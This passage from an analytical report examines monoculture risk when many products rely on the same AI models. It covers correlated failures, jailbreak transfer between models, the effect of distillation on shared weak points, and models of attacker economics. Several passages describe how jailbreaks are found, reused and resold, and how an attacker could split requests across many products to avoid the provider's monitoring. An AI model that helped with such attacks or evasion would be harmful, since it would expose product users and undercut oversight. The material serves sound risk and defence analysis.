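In the reply paired with Geer's piece, Dave Aucsmith argued that companies standardise for good reasons. Several systems cost more to buy, maintain and adapt custom software for than one. He pointed out that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect grounding one of them.

ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) argues that diversity can weaken security, because security staff are scarce and a team that has to keep up with eight different web servers and five databases will probably secure them worse than one of each. Schneier agrees, and thinks one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert people.

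These objections are convincing for a single company, but Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about whole sectors. They proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. A company can follow that rule and still run only one operating system, as long as its competitors choose differently. The airline example even supports their case, because different airlines standardise on different aircraft, so a defect in one type does not ground every airline.

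There may not be enough variety to buy, which is a harder problem. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organisation with operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but he could not think of more than three vendors. Schneier contrasts computing with South American potato farming, which relies on hundreds of varieties, and concludes that two varieties are little better than one. This is a significant concession, because he had signed a report claiming that a 50% cap would remove the risk.

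That cap on the largest share is a crude way to limit concentration, as the concentration index H shows. Two systems with half the market each satisfy the cap and give H = 0.5. By Menlo Ventures' 2026 estimates of spending on AI models, H is lower, about 0.41, but the market breaks the cap because Anthropic has 55%.

Schneier also objects that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a network with more kinds of parts gives an attacker more chances. This applies to someone looking for help with a weapon, who needs only one model that will provide it and has more to choose from when models vary. Variety does protect against attackers who want to hit many products at once, because a single attack is less likely to work on all of them.

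### Which attacks variety stops

In 2007, the US Air Force was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers and wanted to know whether this was wise. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a Cornell computer scientist, not to be confused with Schneier) held a workshop with 18 speakers from industry and universities. The resulting report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divides attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit, and the answer to the Air Force's question depends on that kind.

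| What the attack exploits | If all machines are alike | If machines differ |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration: somebody set the machine up badly | Safer, because experts can prepare one careful setup | Riskier, because some machine is almost certainly set up wrong |
| Technology: a flaw in the software itself | Riskier, because every machine has the flaw | Safer |
| Trust: machines in a group accept what the others send | Not protected | Riskier, because any weak machine is a way in to the rest |

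The workshop's participants believed that bad configuration was the most common source of trouble, although they had no data on it, so they advised the Air Force to standardise. They expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software, and recommended countering this with artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly rearranges each copy of a program without changing what it does. An attack that depends on where something sits in memory then works on one copy but only crashes the next. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) call the combination of a monoculture and automated diversity "a very sensible defense". Microsoft had already announced a similar technique for Windows Vista in 2006, and eWeek reports that Geer felt vindicated.

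Artificial diversity does not always work, and when it does, it turns a break-in into a crash, which is still a problem for anyone who needs the machine to keep running. Stamp adds that it helps against flaws in a particular program's implementation, but not against flaws in a protocol, the common rules that all programs must follow to communicate.

A jailbreak is mostly a technology attack, the kind that uniformity makes worse. The closest equivalent to a copy of Windows with rearranged memory is a model from a separate training run, and Chang and colleagues' experiment showed that such models have partly different weak points. But Windows can rearrange its memory with very little computation, whereas a second training run of a leading model is very expensive. It is also unclear whether jailbreaks count as protocol flaws or programming errors in Stamp's distinction. Current models' inability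 to separate instructions from other text is more like a protocol flaw, but the partial overlap that Chang and colleagues measured suggests that jailbreaks are a bit of both.

AI agents are open to configuration and trust attacks too. A refund agent whose maker forgot to set a spending limit is badly configured, and a standard setup prepared by experts would help. An agent that acts on whatever another company's agent sends it has a trust problem, and choosing a different model won't fix it.

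### Guarding one basket

Some critics objected to the cost of variety and also argued that uniformity is itself a defence. Schneier quotes Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket. On this view, if everyone uses the same system, the best people can work on it, everybody learns from each attack, and one patch fixes it for all.

*Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes a defense that relies on software being identical. Copies of the same program divide up the work of monitoring for attacks, and a copy that detects one alerts the others. The warning is useful to every copy because they are all exposed to the same attack. The provider of a hosted model is in a similar position without having to coordinate separate copies, because requests from every product that uses the model pass through its gateway.

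The UK AI Security Institute's view that robustness depends mainly on how much effort companies put into safeguards gives critics of the monoculture argument some support. A provider with many customers can pay for a lot of safeguard work, while a market split among thirty small providers might have thirty models that each take ten minutes to break.

A popular model isn't necessarily well guarded, though. Stamp considered the idea that some software became dominant because it was the most secure, but found it unpersuasive given how bad computer security was. There is little more reason to believe it of AI models, since the institute found that more capable models, which buyers tend to want, were barely harder to break.

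A single patch also proved less useful than it sounds. Geer and colleagues counted 39 Microsoft patches between January and mid-September 2003, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. Some organisations that ran critical systems held off patching because they feared a patch would break something. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months.

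### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

More recent work on *algorithmic* monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm for their decisions, shows that this reliance can do harm even without an attack. Hiring is the usual example. In 2021, HireVue said that 700 companies used its screening tools, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from a single vendor. If both buy it, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

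Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally unsuitable. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the excellent candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the excellent candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 15% of the time.

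If both firms use their own evaluators, whoever hires first misses the excellent candidate 40% of the time. The other firm then has to choose between the excellent candidate and one unsuitable one, and its evaluator ranks the excellent candidate higher 70% of the time (60%, plus half of the 20% of cases in which it ranks the excellent candidate second of the original three). Both firms therefore miss only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. The less accurate method finds the excellent candidate more often because the second firm doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

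Neither firm will stick with its evaluator, however. The table gives a firm's chance of ending up with the excellent candidate, averaged over who hires first:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it and both end up at 42.5% instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that makes both worse off. One condition is that when two equally good rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second is better off when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

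In the example, the loss is small and occurs only if the algorithm's success rate is between about 67% and 76%. Below that range, a firm does better to keep its evaluator if its rival buys the algorithm, and above it, both firms do better by sharing the algorithm. Later work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much overall welfare a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms account for their rivals having the same list, instead of just working down it.

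The loss in the hiring model comes from two firms competing for one person, and nothing quite like that happens when two airlines use the same chat model. But the incentive problem applies to both cases. If one model takes five hours to jailbreak and another takes four, every company has a reason to choose the five-hour model, and once they all have, a single five-hour search finds a jailbreak that works against all of them. Stamp noticed the same conflict in 2004 and called it a "tragedy of the (security) commons". A product maker that chose the second-best model for variety would have a less secure product, while most of the benefit would go to others.

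### AI systems that make the same mistakes

If one firm wrongly rejects a job applicant, another may still hire them, unless every firm makes the same mistake. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this shared failure outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, 4% of applicants should be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual figure is 12%, the measure is 3.

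They tested whether systems that share parts are more likely to fail the same people. On three datasets used to study fairness, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. To their surprise, sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. With both an image model and a language model, much depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small layer on top of the shared model gave more uniform failures than adjusting the whole model. Many of today's product makers adjust nothing and just write instructions for a hosted model, so their products' failures might be even more uniform, although the experiment didn't test that.

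In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial services rather than laboratory models. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found that all available services failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would explain. When one service improved, it was mostly on inputs that some competitor already handled correctly, so the people whom every service failed gained little.

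Language models show the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options per question, two randomly chosen wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more, but larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

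Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of agreement on mistakes that corrects for chance. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) summarises their result as showing that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. Ghanem also cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same coding errors.

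Overlapping training data is an obvious possible reason why different companies' models share weaknesses, since competitors train on much of the same public text, but it can't be the whole explanation. Separately built systems can also fail in the same way because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem recalls that Knight and Leveson had people independently write 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

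None of these studies of AI systems involved an attacker. They measured mistakes on ordinary questions, photographs, job applications and programming tasks, whereas a jailbreak is a request designed to make a model fail. Two models could make quite different mistakes in ordinary use and still share a jailbreak, because an attacker can search through thousands of requests for one that works on both. The results are a reason to suspect that models from different companies share weak points, but they don't measure those weak points.

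Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, bring the attacker back into the analysis. Their measure is the smallest number of different attacks needed to break a given share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. In a group of ten, the result is 0.1 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if each model needs a different attack. Since finding the true minimum is impractical, they look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat. The resulting count can be higher than the true minimum but never lower.

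They applied this to two groups of open models before and after training them on answers from the same teacher, first DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to get a harmful answer to one request out of every model in the group:

| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
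| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The extra training may have caused part of the drop simply by making each model weaker. In a separate test on ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the average model's resistance fell by only 5.3%, so growing similarity probably accounts for some of the drop. The groups are tiny, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues searched for attacks with full access to the models' weights, which attackers don't have for hosted models. Still, the finding agrees with Angell and colleagues' earlier result that jailbreaks transfer better between two models after one has trained on the other's answers. A company that switches to a different open model for safety may get less variety than it expects if both models learned from the same teacher.

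### Jailbreaks are not worms

The first two premises of the 2003 argument apply to jailbreaks with little change. Products built on the same model share its weaknesses, and attackers have good reason to reuse attacks that work. However, the argument's claim about cascading failure does not apply to jailbreaks.

Geer described an attack that turns each victim into an attacker. If every infected computer infects two more, a worm passes a million machines in about twenty rounds, and its author can be asleep by then. A jailbreak stays where somebody typed it. To use it on ten thousand products, an attacker has to reach each of them, and at a minute apiece that takes a week. (Hostile instructions that one agent passes to another might spread by themselves, but that is closer to prompt injection.)

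This difference matters less than it seems, since attackers can automate the work. A hundred accounts running in parallel can do the week's work in under two hours. Attackers can also share a jailbreak, and then it does spread, though from person to person.

Software diversity is more effective against worms than against jailbreaks. Spreading users across several systems protects against a worm in two ways: there are fewer machines to infect, and each infected machine has more trouble finding the next one. If each infects fewer than one other, on average, before somebody cleans it up, the outbreak dies out, even if many vulnerable machines remain. A jailbreak has no such threshold. Halving the number of products built on a model halves the number the jailbreak can reach, which helps, but much less. Old arguments for software diversity that rely on stopping an epidemic therefore overstate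 its benefits for AI.

Repair also differs, because the provider of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, which Microsoft could not do for home computers in 2003. Open-weight models are closer to Microsoft's situation. The developer can publish a safer version, but each company has to decide to install it. When Slammer struck, Microsoft's patch had been available for six months, but the owners of the infected machines had not installed it.

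## Measuring how failures fall together

Spreading products across several models costs money. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how much less often the products would then fail together. A simple probability model shows which quantities matter here, although it leaves out nearly everything about how jailbreaks work.

### A year in a market of shared models

Suppose a market has several foundation models, and a share sᵢ of all products runs on model i. Each year, attackers break each model with probability p, where breaking a model means finding a jailbreak and using it widely on products before anyone stops it. If finding a jailbreak were enough, p would be close to 1, because the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. When attackers break a model, all products on it are exposed, although filters may still protect some.

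Breaks of different models may be related. Let ρ be the correlation between any two models' breaks, which is 0 if the breaks are independent and 1 if both models always break in the same years.

Write Bᵢ = 1 if model i breaks during the year and Bᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. The share of products exposed is then X = Σ sᵢBᵢ. Its average is p, because each Bᵢ averages p and the shares add up to 1. Each Bᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p), so

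Var(X) = p(1 − p) [ Σ sᵢ² + ρ Σ sᵢsⱼ ]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different models. The first sum is the concentration index H. The second is 1 − H, because the two together make (Σ sᵢ)², which is 1. Therefore

Var(X) = p(1 − p) [ ρ + (1 − ρ)H ]

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the same bracketed term for AI agents that manage people's savings and calls it "effective concentration". If N models have equal shares, H is 1/N, and the term becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use that version to separate the risk that shrinks as the number of agents grows from a floor that doesn't shrink. Insurers do similar variance calculations for portfolios of customers exposed to cloud outages, as in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026).

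The average exposure is p whether the market has one model or fifty, so variety changes how exposure is spread over time but not how many products jailbreaks expose over the long run. Concentration affects that spread through the term (1 − ρ)H, which shrinks as ρ grows. If every jailbreak transfers to every model, ρ is 1, the term is zero, and a market with fifty suppliers has the same risk of simultaneous failure as a market with one.

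Kohli's simulation of a stock market illustrates both extremes. Trading agents received false pessimistic news for five days, and Kohli measured how far prices fell in basis points (hundredths of a percent). When the news reached only the agents on one provider's model, prices fell further the larger that provider's share of agents: 105 basis points at 80%, 67 at 40%, and 19 at 10%, in a market with ten equal providers. When the news reached agents on every provider's model, prices fell by 122 basis points in the most concentrated market and 128 in the market with ten equal providers.

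### A thousand products

This example uses made-up numbers to compare three markets, each with 1,000 products and p = 0.1. In the first, all the products use one model. In the second, they are split evenly among ten models that break independently. The third also has ten models, but each year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds a jailbreak that breaks all of them.

In the third market, each model breaks with probability q in a year without the common jailbreak. Keeping p at 0.1 requires 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1, so q is about 0.053. Two given models then both break with probability 0.05 + 0.95q², or about 0.0526, compared with 0.01 if their failures were independent. Dividing the difference by p(1 − p) = 0.09 gives ρ ≈ 0.47.

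| | One model | Ten independent models | Ten models, 5% chance of a common jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of products exposed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 300 | 95 | 218 |
| Chance that at least one model falls | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| Chance that all products are exposed | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |
| Average number exposed in the worst 5% of years | 1,000 | 329 | 1,000 |

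With ten independent models, failures are much more common but much smaller. At least one model fails in about two years out of three, but usually only one or two do, and all ten almost never fail in the same year. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs only one model to fail, and so has a much better chance in a given year with ten independent models than with one. Robbing every refund agent at once is much harder with independent models, because all of them have to fail.

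A 5% chance of a common jailbreak removes much of the benefit of using many models. The inverse of the bracket in the variance formula is the number of equal, independent models that would give the same variance. In the third market that number is 1.9, so its ten models give about the same variance as two independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, because the standard deviation can't fall below about 206 products.

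In the actual market, H rose from 0.28 in 2025 to 0.41 in 2026, if spending shares are a fair guide to product shares. Bringing it back to 0.28 would cut the standard deviation from 192 products to 159 if breaks were independent, but only from 249 to 236 if ρ were 0.47. Consumer chatbot use is even more concentrated. Kohli cites data from StatCounter, a web analytics company, showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66.

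The last row of the table uses a measure that banks call expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. By that measure the third market is no safer than the first. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general result of this kind. Both work at the Federal Reserve, though the views are their own. They consider a large number of agents, each with its own small independent losses averaging μ, plus a shared shock that costs every agent M and arrives with probability p₀. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in the worst fraction 1 − τ of cases approaches

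M p₀ / (1 − τ) + μ

provided the shock is no more likely than 1 − τ. If the shock has a 5% chance and one looks at the worst 5% of cases, the first term is simply M. The measure counts the shock in full, no matter how many agents share it. Their examples of such a shock include a jailbreak.

Variance alone doesn't determine the chance of a total failure. Suppose some years are worse than others for every model, perhaps because attackers have learned a new technique, but no single jailbreak works on all of them. If each year's chance of a break is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 1/9 and 1, then p, ρ and the standard deviation are exactly the same as in the third market, but the chance that all ten models fall is about 1%, not 5%. A regulator who knew H and ρ precisely would still have to find out whether the correlation came from jailbreaks that work on every model or just from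 bad years.

### What value ρ might take

Nobody has measured ρ for jailbreaks in the sense used here. Measuring it would take a long record of which models attackers broke in which years, but leading models change several times a year.

Chang and colleagues measured correlations between pretraining runs, but these can't replace the yearly ρ, because they compare how often a fixed set of prompts breaks each model, and an attacker can keep trying new prompts. Suppose one new jailbreak in a hundred works on all ten models. If attackers find fifty independent jailbreaks in a year, the chance that at least one works on all ten is about 40%. The yearly ρ can therefore be high even if most individual jailbreaks transfer poorly.

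Ross and colleagues did estimate a correlation among current models, but in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. Averaging what remained over any number of models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. (This is close to the 0.47 above only by coincidence.) More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

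This evidence comes from trading habits rather than safeguards, and from only 21 pairs of models. But the provider result is consistent with a warning in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) that company and architecture labels are weak proxies for independent failure. A market can therefore have a low H and a high ρ.

Estimates of correlation also depend on choices that the data can't settle. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points to two: what independence would look like, and which models and test items to compare. For instance, two badly defended models will often break in the same year just because each breaks often. In the model above, this is a high p, not a high ρ, but a simple tally of joint failures would make it look like a shared weakness. An estimate of ρ based on leading hosted models could also differ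 considerably from one that included small open ones.

### When harm grows faster than the number of products

If every exposed product loses the same amount, the three markets have the same average loss and differ only in how much losses vary. A company that dislikes this variation would pay to reduce it, as people pay for insurance, but society as a whole would have little reason to care. Concentration raises the average loss only if a product loses more when many others are hit at the same time.

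One reason failures may do more harm when they happen together is that help is scarce. Suppose security firms can deal with 200 companies at once, and every company beyond the first 200 loses three times as much because it has to wait. If an ordinary loss counts as one unit, the average yearly loss is 260 units with one model, 117 with ten independent models, and 183 with ten models and a 5% chance of a common jailbreak. The average number of exposed products is 100 in every case. Using ten independent models instead of one lowers the average loss by 143 units a year, and the 5% chance of a common jailbreak removes nearly half of that reduction.

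*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* makes a similar argument about ordinary software. In its model, a firm's expected loss is higher when all its software is alike, so even a firm that cares only about its average loss should want some variety. If variety left the expected loss unchanged, only firms that dislike risk would want it.

When one fix serves every victim, each additional victim adds less to the total loss than the one before, so a concentrated market would have a lower average loss than a diverse one. For a jailbreak that makes shopping assistants give embarrassing replies, this seems more likely than a shortage of help, in which each additional victim would add more.

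Harm can also grow out of proportion when agents pass trouble on to one another. Although a jailbreak stays where someone typed it, an agent that it has taken over can send bad instructions or stolen credentials to other agents. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a random network in which each agent is connected to c others on average and passes a compromise along each connection with probability q. What matters is the product β = cq. Below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out after reaching a few others, even if the network has millions. Above 1, it can reach a fraction S of the whole network, where S solves

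S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The change is abrupt. A large outbreak doesn't happen when β is 0.9, but one can reach 18% of all agents at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5.

Dividing the network into m sealed-off segments limits an outbreak to one segment, or S/m of the total, but only if it starts in one place. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who can start in several segments reaches all of those, and one who can start in every segment reaches the whole network. Someone with a jailbreak of a shared model may be able to start in every segment. This is perhaps the most worrying combination in their monograph, because the shared model defeats a safeguard that would otherwise work. Nagaraj and Lee call all their numbers illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement of β for agents in use.

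Components other than the AI model can also make losses pile up. In Kohli's simulation, the largest market-wide falls came from automatic rules that sell shares when prices become volatile. Spreading clients across more providers changed Kohli's measure of these falls by 0.2%, while giving the agents different selling rules, spreading their trades over several days and adding a circuit breaker cut it by 63%. This result may apply only to markets, where everyone's selling moves the same price. But two hundred refund agents built on ten different models could still share payment software or a default spending limit, and H would not reflect this.

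### Attackers who choose their targets

The analysis so far has assumed that every model is equally likely to be broken. But attackers choose which models to work on, so concentration affects the average as well as the spread.

Suppose attackers have time to work on only one model a year and succeed half the time. If they pick the most widely used model, the expected share of products exposed is half that model's share. That is 50% in a market with one model, 5% in a market with ten equally used models, and about 28% with the shares in Menlo's 2026 estimates, counting each provider as one model. If the attackers instead pick models with probability proportional to their use, the expected share exposed is half of Σ sᵢ², or H/2. Average exposure is then proportional to the index, so concentration is harmful even without assuming that help is scarce.

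This effect depends on attackers having limited time. If they can work on all ten models, each model again has the same chance of being broken, and the average no longer depends on H. Transfer weakens the effect too, since a jailbreak found on the most popular model may also work on the others. Attackers who understand this will look for jailbreaks that transfer, so ρ depends partly on the attackers' choices.

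Nagaraj and Lee's theory accounts for the objection that a popular model is also likely to be the best defended, and that breaking it attracts police attention. In their model, the gain from breaking the shared model grows with the number of agents that use it, while the difficulty and risk of breaking it do not. A rational attacker therefore prefers easier targets until the number of agents passes a threshold. Stronger safeguards and a greater risk of punishment raise that threshold. A provider whose safeguards improve as fast as its customer base grows could stay below it, and the UK AI Security Institute's finding that robustness depends mostly on effort suggests that this is at least possible.

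Attackers also differ in their aims. A criminal who wants money will mostly choose easy targets, whereas a state that wants disruption may hardly care how much money or effort an attack takes. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the worst cases come from the second kind of attacker, and that a history made up mainly of small criminal attacks is little help in predicting them. This is plausible, but it means the historical record can't support their conclusion. Estimates of the worst cases have to rely on other evidence, such as tests of how much effort a jailbreak takes.

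### Counting the attacks needed to break a group of models

One way to avoid guessing at yearly probabilities is to count how many different attacks it would take to break most of a group of models. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) did this for ordinary software. In a simulation with ten versions of each program, attackers needed fewer exploits when the versions' vulnerabilities were more correlated. They needed fewer still when each version was more likely to be vulnerable, so diversity offered less protection when the programs were badly made.

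In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced Systemic Adversarial Robustness, a count of attacks per model that applies the same idea to AI models. They compute it separately for each harmful request.

Finding the smallest count is what computer scientists call a set-cover problem. Imagine six models and three attacks:

- Attack A breaks models 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Attack B breaks models 1, 2 and 5.
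- Attack C breaks models 3, 4 and 6.

Attacks B and C together break all six models, so the robustness of the whole group is 2/6, or 0.33. An attacker who only wants to break four of the six needs only A, so robustness at that level is 1/6, or 0.17. The main argument for the new measure is that neither number can be worked out from the models' individual success rates. An average transfer rate isn't enough either, because a moderate rate could come from one cluster of very similar models or from weak links between all of them.

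The example also shows how the greedy method, the shortcut that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, can give too high an answer. It starts with A, because A breaks four models, and then needs both B and C to finish, so it gives three when the true answer is two.

They prove a limit on this error. If k is the true minimum and τ the number of models to be broken, the greedy count is at most

(1 + ln τ / α) k

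Here α measures how close each search comes to the best available attack, and a value of 1 means the search always finds that attack. With eight models and a perfect search, the count could be up to about three times too high, though the real error is probably much smaller in groups of this size. Because α can't be observed, the formula can't guarantee the accuracy of any particular result.

### What distillation did to the count

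The measure's most important use so far has been to test whether training different models on the same teacher's answers gives them the same weaknesses. The cleanest evidence comes from a toy problem, recognising handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues further trained 20 varied image classifiers on 240,000 images labelled by one teacher model. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the group. Individual classifiers did not become noticeably easier to break, so the loss of variety was not just a side effect of weaker models.

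In the groups of six and eight language models, breaking every model also took fewer attacks after each teacher, first DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker rarely needs every model, though, and the figures for half of each group are lower from the start:

| Average number of attacks needed to break half the group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
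| Six models | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models from five developers | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Even before shared training, one or two attacks were typically enough to break half of either group. Distillation mostly removed the protection provided by the last few models that had resisted. For an attacker who wants to hit many products, but not necessarily all of them, these groups offered little variety from the start.

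Nearly all of the decline in the group of eight came from the first teacher, while nearly all of the decline in the group of six came from the second. If sharing a teacher were the whole explanation, one might expect the two groups to respond more similarly.

Part of the answer may be that the group of six started as base models, which had no safety training and little practice at answering requests. A base model can fail to give a harmful answer because it fails to give a coherent one. Training on a capable teacher's answers would make its answers more coherent, so the model would look easier to break even if its weak points had not become more like the other models'. The group of eight, whose models had already had further training, is better evidence, and so is the test on ten small models. In that test, the group's robustness dropped significantly after 5% of one pass through the training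 data, while the average model's own robustness took about three times as long to drop significantly.

All of this concerns open models that are far smaller than the leading hosted ones and have no classifiers or account monitoring. The true number of attacks could be much higher against hosted models, whose weights an attacker can't see.

The estimates also depend on the attack method. A weak search finds fewer broadly effective attacks and makes a group look more varied than it is. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same downward trend with several other methods, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Each attack in these tests also targeted only one harmful request. Breaking a group with two attacks per request is much easier than finding two universal jailbreaks that break it for every request.

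Finally, the measure counts every model once, regardless of how many products use it. Weighting each model by its number of products would better reflect systemic risk, and could change the result considerably. If 55% of products used one model, a jailbreak that worked only on that model would still expose more than half of the market.

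## What a jailbroken model does to the products built on it

Weighting a model by the number of products that use it makes sense only if each extra product adds to the harm, which depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers want help that the provider has promised to refuse, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. To them, a product is just a way to reach the model. Others want something the product has, such as its customers' data or the ability to make payments.

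### When the attacker wants forbidden help

Someone who wants help writing malicious software needs only one product that will give it, and jailbreaking a second shopping assistant gets them nothing new. If cᵢ is the effort of getting the help through product i, what matters is the smallest effort across all N products:

effort needed = min(c₁, c₂, …, c_N)

A single poorly guarded product can lower this minimum a lot, so adding more products raises the risk mainly by making it more likely that one of them is poorly guarded. Adding well-guarded products doesn't change the minimum, even if there are a thousand of them.

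These products also make an attacker harder to notice, because the model's provider usually sees the product maker's account rather than the individual user. If an attacker puts a few questions to each of forty shopping assistants, the provider sees forty business customers, each with a handful of strange requests among thousands of ordinary ones. The provider has to compare traffic across customers to connect those requests. It also can't easily block one shopper unless the shop passes on an identifier for each user, and suspending the shop's whole account would cut off every honest shopper too.

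In each product, the attacker may still need an account, must get past the product's own filters, and must keep access for days if the project is long. Account checks therefore help, as do filters that reject off-topic requests, such as a request to a shopping assistant for malicious software. Narrow permissions and human approval help very little, because the harm happens outside the product, after the attacker has copied the answer.

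An open-weight model is often an attacker's easiest way in. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them for Cisco. Single messages got a model to break its rules 13% of the time on average, and longer conversations did so 64% of the time. The rates for conversations ranged from 26% for a small Google model to 93% for Mistral's Large-2. The Google model did slightly worse than average on single messages, so testing only those would have missed its relative strength in longer conversations.

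These percentages cover 102 kinds of rule-breaking, many much less serious than weapons, and an AI judge decided what counted as a violation. Cisco also sells the testing software that produced them. But other evidence is consistent with these results. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that one class of attack worked on every open-weight model tested, often more than 95% of the time.

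An attacker who can get forbidden help from an open model has no reason to seek it from a shop's chatbot. Products are therefore a concern for this kind of misuse mainly when the model behind them is hosted and clearly more capable than anything a person can download. Hosted models also have trouble with persistent attackers. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that leading closed models ranked differently when tested with conversations than when tested with single messages.

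One working jailbreak can serve many people if somebody resells it. *Malla* (2024), an early study of malicious AI services, examined 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. It identified 14 such services and obtained samples of nine. One application in the study, FreedomGPT, used an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could download, so its users didn't need a jailbreak. The market may have changed in the three years since, but its economics probably haven't. A seller can supply every buyer through one model, and the harm grows with the number of buyers.

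### When the product itself is the target

A thief who takes $100 through one refund agent can take another $100 through the next, so these losses add up. But after a jailbreak makes the model cooperate, the thief still has to learn each product's tools and refund rules, and how to collect the money.

Let qᵢ be the chance that the attack works in product i, gᵢ the attacker's gain if it does, Lᵢ the victims' loss, and cᵢ the cost of adapting the attack to that product and trying it. An attacker who wants a profit will bother with product i only if qᵢgᵢ > cᵢ, so the expected total loss is

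loss = Σ qᵢLᵢ, summed over the products where qᵢgᵢ > cᵢ

Suppose each of two hundred refund agents can lose $100. An unmodified attack costs $1 to try and works on 30% of the agents, so attackers try it on all of them and take about $6,000. A version tailored to each agent would work on all of them and take $20,000. No thief will tailor the attack if it takes $150 of a skilled person's time per agent, but if software can do it for $5, the loss more than triples. The number of products limits the total possible loss, and the cost of adapting the attack largely determines how much of that total attackers take.

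A jailbreak stays in the conversation where someone uses it. If a user jailbreaks a financial assistant into recommending a bad investment, only that user reads the advice. To hurt other people, the attacker needs something the product shares between users, such as a database, a payment system or stored notes that the model rereads later.

### Three products on one model

A shop's chatbot, a coding agent and a bank assistant could all use the same hosted model, one that is vulnerable to a particular jailbreak. The chatbot answers questions from anyone and can issue refunds. The coding agent edits a software company's files and runs commands. The bank assistant talks to logged-in customers and can look up balances and prepare transfers.

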